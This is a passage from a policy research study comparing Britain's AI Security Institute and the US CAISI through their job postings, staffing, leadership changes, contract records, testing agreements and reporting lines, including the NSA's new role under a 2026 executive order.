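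After the name change, the wording shifted towards security without dropping safety. The AI Security Institute's *Talent Partner* (2025), an autumn job posting for a recruiter, still describes the institute's mission as understanding the safety of advanced AI. It then says the institute concentrates on "risks with security implications", and lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and loss of control. In June 2026 the institute's website still included research on how AI influences people's views and on society's resilience. The two society specialists in the Commission's register were added five and eight months after the name change.

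This supports Hogarth more than Birtwistle, but only on which subjects the institute covered, because a list of teams does not show their size. AISI could have moved half its researchers from social questions to cyber misuse without closing a team, and postings would show the shift only if the institute advertised nearly every vacancy.

The requirements in a job posting are more informative about the role than the opening text, which may be reused across postings. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* and *Chief Research Officer* open with the same paragraph, which lists national security first among four things that advanced AI will affect. That paragraph is therefore weak evidence that the institute wanted a director with security experience. In the requirements for the institute's *Strategy Lead*, a background in national security, science or digital policy was desirable, and applicants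 needed only one of them.

Clearance is harder to study at AISI. British departments usually state a vetting level in their job postings, from a basic identity and criminal-record check up to "developed vetting" for regular access to top-secret material. Job boards may omit the level, so the original posting is the safer source. Nationality rules give some indirect evidence. The American centre requires employees to be US citizens, whereas AISI tells applicants that it may be able to hire people of any nationality. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from *The New York Times*, describes an American who leads the team that tries to break through AI models' safeguards. An institute run like an intelligence agency would probably not give a foreigner that job, although AISI may keep its most secret work separate from his team.

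### How many people, and who they are

DSIT (2026), in its annual report for the year to March, wrote that AISI had grown to more than 100 technical staff. The *New York Times* article gives "roughly 100 employees" in total, but AISI also has policy, operations and strategy teams, so the newspaper may have mistaken the technical figure for the total. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, announcing that it had hired an AISI strategist, describes growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff". "Hundreds" would be right if the other teams had nearly as many people as the technical staff, but it could also overstate a total of about 150.

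A headcount such as "100+" can stay on a website for a year while staff join and leave. AISI may have high turnover, because all 15 recruits in the Commission's register had 24-month terms. If all 100 technical staff were on such terms, the institute would have to renew or replace about 50 of them a year. The earliest of the 15 terms end around April 2027, which would be a good time to check which of the jobs have become permanent. A government that extends temporary posts year after year has probably made the work part of its routine.

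The AI Security Institute says its technical staff have worked in industry, universities and nonprofit labs. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The institute mentions the national security community when describing its policy, operations and strategy teams. This suggests that people from AI labs do most of the testing and that those from intelligence are more often in other roles, but the institute gives no numbers. Counting staff from their public profiles would not give reliable numbers either, because former intelligence officers tend to have little online presence.

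In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite lower pay. They link to the Commission's article, which explains the recruitment process but does not report how many people joined or left.

The American centre has published no comparable headcount. The 2025 edition of Gates and Szakal's budget slides, which Szakal presented alone that June, put NIST's staff losses at about 420 by May, but that figure does not show how many worked on AI. Some were probationary employees, meaning recent recruits or people new to their posts. The centre had been hiring only months before, so it may have lost a larger share of its staff than NIST as a whole.

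The centre's $11 million would pay for roughly 31 people at the $350,000 per person that IFP assumes. The real number could be lower if much of the money goes on contracts, or higher if other agencies lend staff. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), calls the centre "tiny" and reports departures but does not say how many people left.

The centre is not recruiting either, and NIST's careers page lists all six teams as "not hiring at this time". NIST last changed the page on 30 September 2026, the day after the executive order on "super intelligence", so it may have only updated the terminology then and stopped hiring earlier. Archived copies from the summer could show when hiring stopped. The 34 new posts are only planned until Congress passes a full-year budget.

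Even a filled post can be hard to match to its posting. AISI advertised for a chief information security officer in January 2024, and the Commission's register records one in October 2025. The institute may have taken 21 months to fill the job, or the first holder may have left and been replaced. Only staff lists from several dates would show which happened.

### Directors and their careers

| Leader | Role | Previous work | Next |
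|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Ilott | AISI founding director | Prime minister's private office | Senior AI post in DSIT |
| Adam Beaumont | AISI interim director, 2025–2026 | GCHQ | GCHQ |
| Henry de Zoete | AISI director from August 2026 | Government AI adviser; company founder | In post |
| Collin Burns | CAISI, April 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Left within days |
| Chris Fall | CAISI director, April–July 2026 | Energy Department in Trump's first term | Resigned |
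| Arvind Raman | CAISI, then CAISSI, acting director from July 2026 | University engineering dean; NIST director | In post |

Beaumont's appointment attracted the most attention. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, read it as a step towards security and defence and away from safety. Transformer, in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, wrote more cautiously that the appointment "appears to cement" a focus on national security and would probably strengthen links with the intelligence agencies.

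Beaumont may also have got the job for his technical experience. His official biography, *Interim Director*, mentions running an AI research lab and serving as GCHQ's chief AI officer, as well as handling terrorist incidents. Ilott had no such technical background. According to *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, he came to the institute from Downing Street, after working on Brexit and Covid-19.

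Later appointments count against the stronger reading. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Beaumont returned to GCHQ and that de Zoete, who had helped set up the institute, replaced him. Nate Burnikell, a civil servant from DSIT, became chief strategy officer, and by late November he and de Zoete were signing as directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). If the arrival of a GCHQ official is evidence of securitization, his replacement by a former start-up founder is evidence of the reverse, so it is more sensible to treat neither as strong evidence. Beaumont may well have brought the institute closer to GCHQ, whatever the reason for his appointment, but joint projects and agreements would be better evidence of that than his career.

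Jade Leung's new title is even easier to misread. Leung was in charge of governance at OpenAI before joining AISI, and became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025 (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). In September 2026 the government named her Security Advisor to the AI Taskforce, a different body from the 2023 taskforce that became AISI. The word "security" entered her title as she was reducing her hours. *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (Cabinet Office, 2026) explains that she was giving up two full-time jobs for personal reasons and would continue to advise on both "safety and security". On a list of appointments, however, the change looks like a senior technologist moving into security work.

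Sources disagree about how many directors the US centre, CAISI, had in 2026. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the Commerce Department chose Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes *The Washington Post* as reporting that Burns started on a Monday and that the White House forced him out that Thursday. Fall left three months later, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* calls this the second change of leadership in that time. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but in early November the centre still had no permanent director.

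None of the three came from the armed forces or an intelligence agency. Fall's former department maintains America's nuclear weapons but also funds much of the country's basic science, so his background could support either reading. According to the *Post*, officials objected to Burns because they were worried about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. They wanted to protect the centre from the influence of an American AI company. The coding rule would not classify that concern as security, and the centre's published list of tasks does not mention it.

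## Contract databases and agreements with outside bodies

Outside companies, universities and nonprofits do some of the two institutes' testing but do not appear on staff lists. Contract records cover part of this work, listing the supplier, date, value and a short description. They show that British officials were buying tests of AI's usefulness in cyberattacks by September 2023, 17 months before AISI put "security" in its name. Contract databases omit the American centre's main agreements with AI companies because those agreements are not purchases.

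### What a contract record contains

| Field | What it records | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | The department or agency that signed | Searching only for a unit that buys under its parent's name |
| Supplier | The company's legal name | Missing misspellings and sister companies |
| Description | The work, often in one sentence | Treating silence about a threat as proof that there is none |
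| Ceiling value | The most the buyer may pay if it uses every option | Reporting it as spending |
| Amount obligated | What the buyer has legally committed so far | Comparing it with another contract's ceiling |
| Dates | Award, start, end and publication | Dating the work by publication |
| Product or industry code | A standard category | Expecting it to identify AI |

The ceiling value causes the most serious errors. Suppose an agency buys a year of testing for $1 million, with options for four more years at the same annual price. The ceiling is $5 million, but the agency has obligated only $1 million and may never use the options. British notices often give one total without making clear how much of it the department must spend. In July 2025 DSIT hired Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, to study what AI models can do in cyberattacks and when acting on their own. DSIT's *AISI Research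 and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) gives an initial estimate of £2.5 million and a total value of £5 million. The difference may be an optional extension, but DSIT does not explain it.

### Searching the American databases

Federal agencies advertise what they want to buy on SAM.gov, and USAspending lists what they have awarded. A search on SAM.gov should use every name the testing centre has had and include closed notices. The researcher then has to check the type of each notice. An agency uses a "sources sought" notice only to ask which companies could do the work, a presolicitation notice to announce a coming competition, and an award notice to name the winner.

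In April 2025, NIST (2025) published a presolicitation for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. The notice's two standard codes stand for scientific consulting and professional support, so nobody searching by code would have recognized it as AI work. NIST planned to sign several basic ordering agreements, which set terms for later orders but commit no money. A researcher could look for those orders on USAspending by selecting NIST as the awarding agency and searching for the solicitation number, distinctive words from the notice and the names of likely suppliers. Each award page gives the amount obligated, the ceiling and later changes. An empty result could mean that NIST ordered nothing or that it described the orders in other words.

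The centre's notices suggest that its interests changed little after the commerce secretary dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025. While it was still the AI Safety Institute, it looked for contractors to measure AI's cyber capabilities (in NIST's *Development of Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessment of AI Models Cyber Capabilities*) and its ability to do AI research (in NIST's *Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing AI Research and Development Capabilities*). The chemical and biological notice also came before the renaming. In September 2025 the centre wanted test data on cybersecurity, criminal misuse and translation, according to Washington Technology's *NIST seeks contractors to build AI testing datasets for security and safety* (2025). That notice, NIST's *Sources Sought Notice for Dataset Generation, Annotation, and Translation for AI systems* (2025), still refers to AI's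 "significant present and future harms".

In February 2026 the centre looked for companies to host open-weight models, which anyone can download, for national security tests (MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*). AI's ability to do AI research does not reappear in the later notices, but five notices are too few to show that the centre dropped the subject. None of the five proves that NIST bought anything.

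### Studies of American AI contracts

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has published three studies that count a federal contract as an AI contract if its description contains "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The first, *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, found 663 contracts over five years. *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024) added newer contracts, and *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) continued the series to March 2026. The first row below uses the 2024 study's figures for the earlier period.

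| Contracts added | Number | Obligated | Ceiling value | Defence share of ceiling value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2022 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million | 76% |
| 2024 study | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 95% |
| 2026 study | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 99% |

The best-known result of the 2024 study, a rise of almost 1,200% in ceiling value, comes almost entirely from 251 new contracts under which agencies had obligated nothing. Of these, 226 had a ceiling of $15 million and 25 had one of $30 million, which adds up to $4.14 billion, or 91% of the total ceiling value. Without them, the ceiling value is $421 million, 19% more than in the earlier period. Larson and colleagues suspect that agencies wrote in the highest value an official could sign for.

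Some of the study's other figures are inconsistent. The $421 million is less than the $675 million that agencies had supposedly obligated. The study counts 657 defence contracts in a period with only 489 new contracts of all kinds, so the 657 must include older contracts. The first study found more than $1 billion of spending on professional and scientific services alone, about three times the ceiling value that its successor gives for everything up to 2022. AI contracting probably grew, but the percentages are not reliable.

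In the 2026 study, agencies had obligated only 8% of the ceiling value. Obligations were almost 11 times those in the 2024 study, but the 2026 study covers about 30 months. The 2024 study covers 12 months by its own description and 20 by the 2026 study's. Annual obligations therefore rose between four and seven times.

The defence share also depends on the measure. In the 2026 study, defence had 99% of the ceiling value but 76% of the contracts. Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts’ 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026) reports that defence received 64.5% of all unclassified contract money in fiscal 2025, so a large defence share is normal across federal contracting, not just in AI. The Pentagon also releases its contract data 90 days late, so a search that ends in March 2026 probably misses its latest awards.

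Different ways of identifying AI contracts produce very different totals. *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), by the market-research company GovWin, found $5.6 billion of obligations over three years, with growth of 6%, while the 2024 Brookings study found $675 million and growth of more than 150%. The Brookings keyword may also have matched company names. The most frequent supplier in the first Brookings study was AI Solutions, an aerospace engineering firm with 56 contracts at NASA, followed by AI Signal Research and AI Biosciences.

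None of these studies separates buying AI from work on its risks. A navigation system for drones and a test of whether a chatbot can help make a nerve agent would both count as AI contracts. The high defence share therefore shows that the armed forces are buying a lot of AI, but it is weak evidence of whether the government regards AI as a threat. CAISI's whole base budget of $11 million is about 0.15% of the obligations in the 2026 study, so even a tenfold increase in the centre's contracts would barely change the total.

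A search that includes the word "security" would still return awards that are mainly for putting AI to use. King & Spalding's *NIST Establishes AI Centers to Advance U.S. Manufacturing Productivity* (2026) describes one such award, $20 million from NIST to the nonprofit MITRE for two AI centres, one for manufacturing and one for the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Risk work can also be part of an ordinary purchase, as when an agency requires a supplier to test its product. The congressional auditor GAO found that the agencies it reviewed did not systematically collect lessons from AI purchases, including lessons about testing requirements.

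### Searching the British databases

Contracts Finder covers smaller British contracts, and Find a Tender covers those above a legal threshold. AISI buys through DSIT, so a researcher should search for the department together with each of the institute's names, and then for known suppliers and terms such as "evaluations" and "red teaming".

Careless data entry makes the databases harder to search. DSIT titled a £5 million contract "5000000" (DSIT, 2025) and a review of AISI's risk assessment methods "Justification" (DSIT, 2025). For tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, DSIT (2025) chose the product code for surveillance systems, left out AISI's name and misspelled the supplier as "Rethinks Priorities". A search for "security" would find DSIT's *Pen-Testing (ITHC) Draw Down Contract for the AI Safety Institute*, which concerns the institute's own computers, and a notice that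 DSIT (2026) had hired Avella Security for "specialist security and programme delivery support", but it would miss most of the biology tests.

One contract can also appear several times. DSIT first published a red-teaming contract with Turing Innovations on Contracts Finder at £107,167. When an extension raised the value to £160,750, DSIT (2024) amended that notice. The contract had now crossed the threshold for Find a Tender, so DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* was also published there. Adding the two notices together would double the contract's value. For a contract with the security company Pattern Labs, the amended notice from DSIT (2024) lists £293,151 in one field and the original £195,434 in another, while the AI Safety Institute's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work*, on Find a Tender, lists only the original value. Both contracts grew by exactly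 50%, the limit British rules then set for many changes made without a new competition.

DSIT also publishes monthly files of payments above £25,000. A researcher can take the supplier names from the notices and add up what the department has paid to each. These totals are the nearest British equivalent of actual spending, but the method works poorly for a company with several DSIT contracts, because a payment entry may not identify the contract. Payments may also include value-added tax, which most notices leave out.

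### AISI's contracts by threat

The table below covers 21 contracts, worth a total of £26.9 million, awarded for AISI and the taskforce that preceded it. It is a sample from the two databases and excludes contracts for protecting the institute's own systems. The columns group the contracts by award date.

| Subject | Before the February 2025 renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 6 contracts, £2.8 million | 1 contract, £5.0 million (also covers autonomy) |
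| Chemistry and biology | 4 contracts, £1.8 million | None |
| Safeguards against misuse | 3 contracts, £0.9 million | None |
| Critical infrastructure | None | 1 contract, £0.3 million |
| Several threats or none stated | 3 contracts, £10.2 million | 3 contracts, £5.8 million |
| Total | 16 contracts, £15.7 million | 5 contracts, £11.1 million |

Thirteen of the 16 earlier contracts concern misuse of AI. DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023) was the first, a £406,100 contract that went to the computer-security company Trail of Bits while the institute was still a taskforce. These contracts support Ian Hogarth's statement that the institute focused on security from the start, and they are better evidence than the job postings because DSIT committed money to the work. But the institute's own staff may have been doing other kinds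 of research at the time, which contracts would not show.

DSIT describes the cyber work quite openly. It hired Gray Swan, an AI security company, first for "Offensive Cyber Capability Measurement" (DSIT, 2024) and later to build non-public exercises that simulate a complete attack. The notice for the later work also spells the company's name "Grey Swan" (DSIT, 2024). Another supplier was to build imitation company networks on which an AI agent could attempt a complete attack (DSIT, 2025).

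Most of the biology notices name a field but not a threat. DSIT (2024) bought "tool-enabled bio evals" from FutureHouse, and DSIT's *LLM Bio Benchmarking* covers models' chemical and biological capabilities in general. In DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024), Imperial College's project company was to give people a laboratory task and help from an internet search, a language model or a human expert. DSIT wanted to know whether models make synthetic biology "accessible to non-experts" and did not mention weapons. A strict coder would mark the threat category "no", although the purpose is fairly clear.

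Fuller documents can change such a result. For a later contract with Pattern Labs, DSIT (2024) gave examples of misuse such as hate speech, malicious code and incitement to violence. PublicTechnology, a trade news site, quotes a longer description that adds chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime and election interference. For a contract with the AI company Faculty, DSIT (2024) asked for a map of the ways someone could attack AI systems, but did not name the attackers. Based on the notices alone, none of the 21 contracts gets three yeses under the coding rule, because DSIT mentions no defence or intelligence partner and no special vetting. The contracts themselves might contain such requirements, and DSIT attaches redacted copies to some notices.

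The largest contracts are often the hardest to code. DSIT's *AISI RU Strategy Services* (2025) describes £4.9 million of work only as "Research Unit Strategy Services". DSIT (2025) gave the consultancy Frontier Economics a contract for up to £3 million of research over two years, on topics that AISI would choose later. A third contract pays the company Smarter Society £2.3 million to run a fund for outside tests of dangerous capabilities (DSIT, 2025), so the notice does not name the organizations that do the testing.

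After the renaming, the contract titled "5000000" paid Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, for two kinds of study. About 20 studies would measure how much AI helps people with a task, and 20 to 40 would examine AI's effects on people. By DSIT's figures for typical studies, the first kind would need about 16,000 hours of participants' time and the second about 3,000 to 60,000, so the contract could be mainly about dangerous skills or mainly about social effects. AISI also continued to pay for work with "safety" in its title, such as DSIT's *Delivery of the 2025/2026 International AI Safety Report* (2025), a £720,000 contract with the Canadian research institute Mila.

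Cyber contracts rise from 18% of the sample's value before the renaming to 45% after it, but that increase comes from one contract, with Rethink Priorities. If that contract is counted at DSIT's initial estimate of £2.5 million rather than its full £5 million, the later share is 29%. The share also depends on which buyer's contracts are counted. In January 2026 DSIT signed a £10.5 million contract with the National Physical Laboratory for a centre that will develop ways to test AI products, but DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) does not mention AISI. Including this contract, with the Rethink Priorities contract at its full £5 million, would reduce the cyber share to 23%.

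Using publication dates instead of award dates would exaggerate the change. DSIT awarded the contracts for the cyberattack tests and the imitation networks before the renaming but published both notices after it, with delays of ten months for the tests and more than five months for the networks. The value of cyber contracts rises from £2.8 million to £5.0 million by award date, and from £1.3 million to £6.5 million by publication date.

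The one infrastructure contract, with the research organization RAND Europe, comes closest to a change of subject. DSIT (2026) asked for ways to monitor the risks of using advanced AI in critical national infrastructure, so that government departments and regulators could prepare for them. These risks include accidents as well as attacks, and the departments and regulators are mostly civilian.

AISI also gives grants, which contract databases do not reliably cover. In the call for its Challenge Fund, AISI offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on "safe and secure" AI. Because the call combines safety and security, a researcher would need descriptions of the winning projects to code the grants by threat.

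### The American centre's agreements with companies

The centre has tested AI companies' models mainly under research agreements. It signed the first with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it signed others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had renegotiated the earlier agreements to match the administration's priorities and completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

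The companies often supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the models can do. Evaluators from across government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST does not say what it changed in the older agreements, so it is unclear whether classified testing was new.

This announcement comes closer to the coding rule's "security" category than any of the 21 British notices. The classified testing justifies a yes for secrecy, and the regular feedback from a group of government experts on AI and national security probably justifies a yes for partner and perhaps for audience. But the rule also requires a named threat or a traditional security tool, and NIST refers only to "national security-related capabilities and risks". A strict coder would record "other", but one who also used the centre's task list would record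 "security" because the list mentions chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

In February 2025, the centre and Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, announced a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with a more specific subject. Under a CRADA, an agency can contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay its partner, so there is no award for USAspending to list. The first result, a chemistry test called DualChem, appeared on 28 October 2026. It has 600 questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes.

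Scale tried the test on about 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A typical model was right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous, and whether they answered did not depend on how the risk compared with the benefit.

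A Scale executive told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry when the company asked which area of national security to start with. This is useful evidence of official priorities, though it comes from the company. The test is still a weak case for "security" under the coding rule because, although it addresses a recognized threat, Scale keeps the questions private to prevent models from learning the answers rather than to protect state secrets.

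Other agreements have little to do with security threats. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* concerns help for federal agencies that want to use AI. In NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, "secure" refers to protecting data during a test. A researcher who counted agreements with "secure" or "security" in the title would include the OpenMined agreement, although it names no threat.

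### What the databases miss

British contract databases also miss research agreements. AISI lists a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind among its featured work, but a contract search would not find it because AISI is not buying anything. Such agreements may matter more than purchases, since only the companies can give a government early access to their models.

Other transaction agreements are a form of contract that American agencies, especially the Defense Department, use for research and prototypes. They are exempt from most procurement rules, and public spending data have covered them unevenly. The Defense Department used them in 2025 to pay frontier AI developers for military uses of AI, not for work on its risks. Contract databases omit transfers between agencies. If another department paid the centre to test a model, the money would move between government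 accounts without a contract.

Subcontracts hide some of the most sensitive work. DSIT's *LLM Benchmarking (Chem)* (2025) records a £950,000 award to the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte to help test AI models in chemistry and biology. Deloitte expected to pass on 9% of this, about £85,500, to another organization for laboratory studies. The notice does not name the laboratory, so a military or police laboratory could be doing that work without appearing in the partner category. Classified awards and the secret budgets that pay for them are missing from public records altogether.

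## Organization charts, reporting lines and publication practice

Budgets, job postings and contracts show what an agency is working on, but researchers need organization charts, mandates and publication records to learn who can stop that work. In the United States, control over AI testing moved during 2026 while the organization chart barely changed. CAISI stayed inside NIST, but the NSA gained the power to decide which models need extra scrutiny, and White House officials reportedly halted CAISI's public reports. Britain's AISI also stayed in its parent department, DSIT, and it still publishes.

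### Comparing charts and mandates

An organization chart shows which units exist on a given date and who manages whom. A mandate is a document that assigns a task, such as a law, an executive order or a minister's announcement. A delegation order transfers powers in writing from a superior to a subordinate. Governments need these orders because laws usually give powers to a minister or secretary, who cannot exercise all of them in person. The US Commerce Department publishes its delegation orders as Department Organization Orders.

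To compare charts, a researcher saves dated copies, follows each unit by its duties rather than its name, and counts the levels between the unit and the minister. The researcher then compares the verbs in successive mandates. If an agency "shall" do something, its officials are responsible for the result. Its officials can block a decision if others must obtain the agency's concurrence, but can only object if others just have to consult it.

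Dated charts can settle small questions about when a reorganization happened. Slides dated 27 March 2026 already showed the centre and the Information Technology Laboratory as separate programmes (NIST, 2026), so any separation came before the change of name. By autumn 2026 NIST's task list for the centre no longer mentioned the laboratory, which might otherwise have suggested a later reorganization.

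Organization charts are of limited use for finding out who has actual authority. A unit can keep its place on the chart while someone else decides what it tests, who sees the results first and whether they are published. Evidence of such decisions is more likely to appear in instructions, letters and publication dates.

### CAISI's position in March 2026

In the March slides, NIST gave CAISI five focus areas:

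- support the adoption of AI throughout the American economy;
- shape international conditions to favour American AI;
- track competition between the United States and China;
- support the secure deployment of American AI;
- protect American AI from adversaries.

None of the five mentions protecting the public from AI. In the last one, the referent object is American AI itself.

The slides on testing, by contrast, describe CAISI as the central hub for testing within government and as chair of the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. The other members were the Pentagon, the NSA, the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. CAISI assessed models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities with both civilian and military uses, and the taskforce was to pass findings to national security agencies for use in their own work.

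Under the coding rule, the taskforce meets the partner and audience criteria. It probably also meets the threat criterion, which would make its work "security", although a strict coder might find "dual-use capabilities" too vague. A coder who read only the five focus areas would record "other". NIST's organization chart would not help with the coding, because most of the taskforce's members work for other departments.

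Other officials were already competing for the work. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House, was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local government. The next day CAISI announced its new testing agreements with companies, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that CAISI had continued testing despite expectations that it would shift to accelerating AI. Later that month Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a *Washington Post* report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models.

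### The NSA's role under Executive Order 14409

President Trump largely settled that dispute on 2 June 2026 with an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary scheme for early government access. They had to consult NIST's director, among others, but the order does not mention CAISI.

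The NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", meaning those whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold. The director must consult several officials on that decision, none of them from the Commerce Department. In March the NSA was an ordinary member of a taskforce that CAISI chaired. Three months later the NSA had authority over the decision, and CAISI's parent agency had a right to be consulted about the design of the process.

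The choice of starting point affects even this comparison. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, the White House added the commerce secretary to the consultation chain after a draft in May. Commerce therefore gained influence compared with that draft but still had a good deal less than under the arrangements in March.

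Developers cannot refuse the designation, even if they deny the government access. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, as saying, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Developers may also never see the assessment, since the agencies share it only "as appropriate".

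The order is coded "yes" for threat, partner, secrecy and audience, so it counts as "security" even at the stricter threshold. But the classified tests cover only cyber capabilities, so the order may just extend the NSA's existing work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes a broader change, from a concern with AI safety under President Biden to one with AI security.

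Summaries of the order can be inaccurate or incomplete, so they can't replace its text. Breaking Defense describes the early access as lasting 30 days before publication, but the order provides for up to 30 days before a developer releases the model to other "trusted partners", which may happen well before the public gets it. The Congressional Research Service omits the Treasury and NIST from its list of bodies involved in the classified tests, so a researcher who coded that list would wrongly conclude that NIST had no part in them.

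Three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum telling intelligence and defence agencies to obtain the most advanced models. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also directs several agencies to work with companies on protecting data centres and AI technology, with the NSA acting through its AI Security Center (not to be confused with the similarly named British institute). The NSA therefore both acquires AI models and evaluates them.

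Both roles may explain a remark by Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, who told a conference in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and would use it. DiMolfetta notes that "access" could mean using a model through a company's own service, running a copy on government computers or testing it for security. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had supplied an unreleased model, and the White House had told companies that the scheme would not cover open-weight models. Although the remark is good evidence of the NSA's ambition, it does little to show that the agency regards AI as a threat, because an agency that only wanted better tools would say the same.

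By December, practice may have gone well beyond the voluntary scheme. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, "like a secret regulatory regime". Trump had stated in the order that nothing in its testing section authorizes mandatory licensing. This is narrower than a ban on mandatory licensing, because officials can still use powers they hold under other laws. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

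### The end of CAISI's public reports

On 9 June 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the article. The instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and to share results inside government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

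Cairncross works in the White House, outside the formal reporting line from CAISI through NIST's director to the commerce secretary. If the *Journal*'s account is correct, an official outside that line stopped the centre's reports, and doing so would not have changed the organization chart.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter dated 26 June and addressed to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The commerce secretary received only a copy, and NIST's director is not listed as a recipient. Budd evidently thought the decision lay with the White House. But the letter cites the *Journal* as its source for the pause, so it does not independently confirm the report.

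Budd did not object to the NSA's role but asked for CAISI to work alongside it, with its research published "to the extent possible". One reason was that open findings help other researchers and testing organizations. Another was that CAISI had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On that argument, publication helps the United States compete with China, so a drop in publication does not necessarily mean that a government has become more concerned with security.

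Budd also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The relevant sentence is loosely drafted, but it more naturally refers to the decision about which models are covered, as DiMolfetta read it. If Budd is right, the NSA gained formal control over some test results as well as over the designation of covered models.

### Informal reporting to the White House

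In November the Associated Press reported, in an article carried by ABC News, that the White House had found another way to direct the centre, by then called CAISSI. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the article does not name. Critics feared that political staff might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

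An informal arrangement needs no delegation order, and the centre still formally reports to NIST's director, who is also the centre's acting head. An organization chart would therefore show neither the arrangement nor most of what happened to the centre in 2026.

| Event in 2026 | Would a chart show it? | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| March: CAISI chairs a taskforce that includes the NSA | No | NIST slides |
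| June: the NSA's director gains the power to designate models | No | Executive order |
| June: officials halt CAISI's public reports | No | Press reports, publication dates |
| June: Senator Budd asks for publication to resume | No | Senate letter |
| August: the NSA seeks access to all models | No | Deputy director's remarks |
| Autumn: CAISI becomes CAISSI | Yes | NIST website |
| November: staff reportedly answer to a White House office | No | Anonymous former officials |

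The one change that a chart would record, the new name, had the least effect on the work.

### The pause in cryptography research

A dispute over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, shows how much agencies can do before they speak publicly. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI, in private talks that began in the summer of 2026, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. CAISI was apparently still receiving sensitive information although it had stopped publishing.

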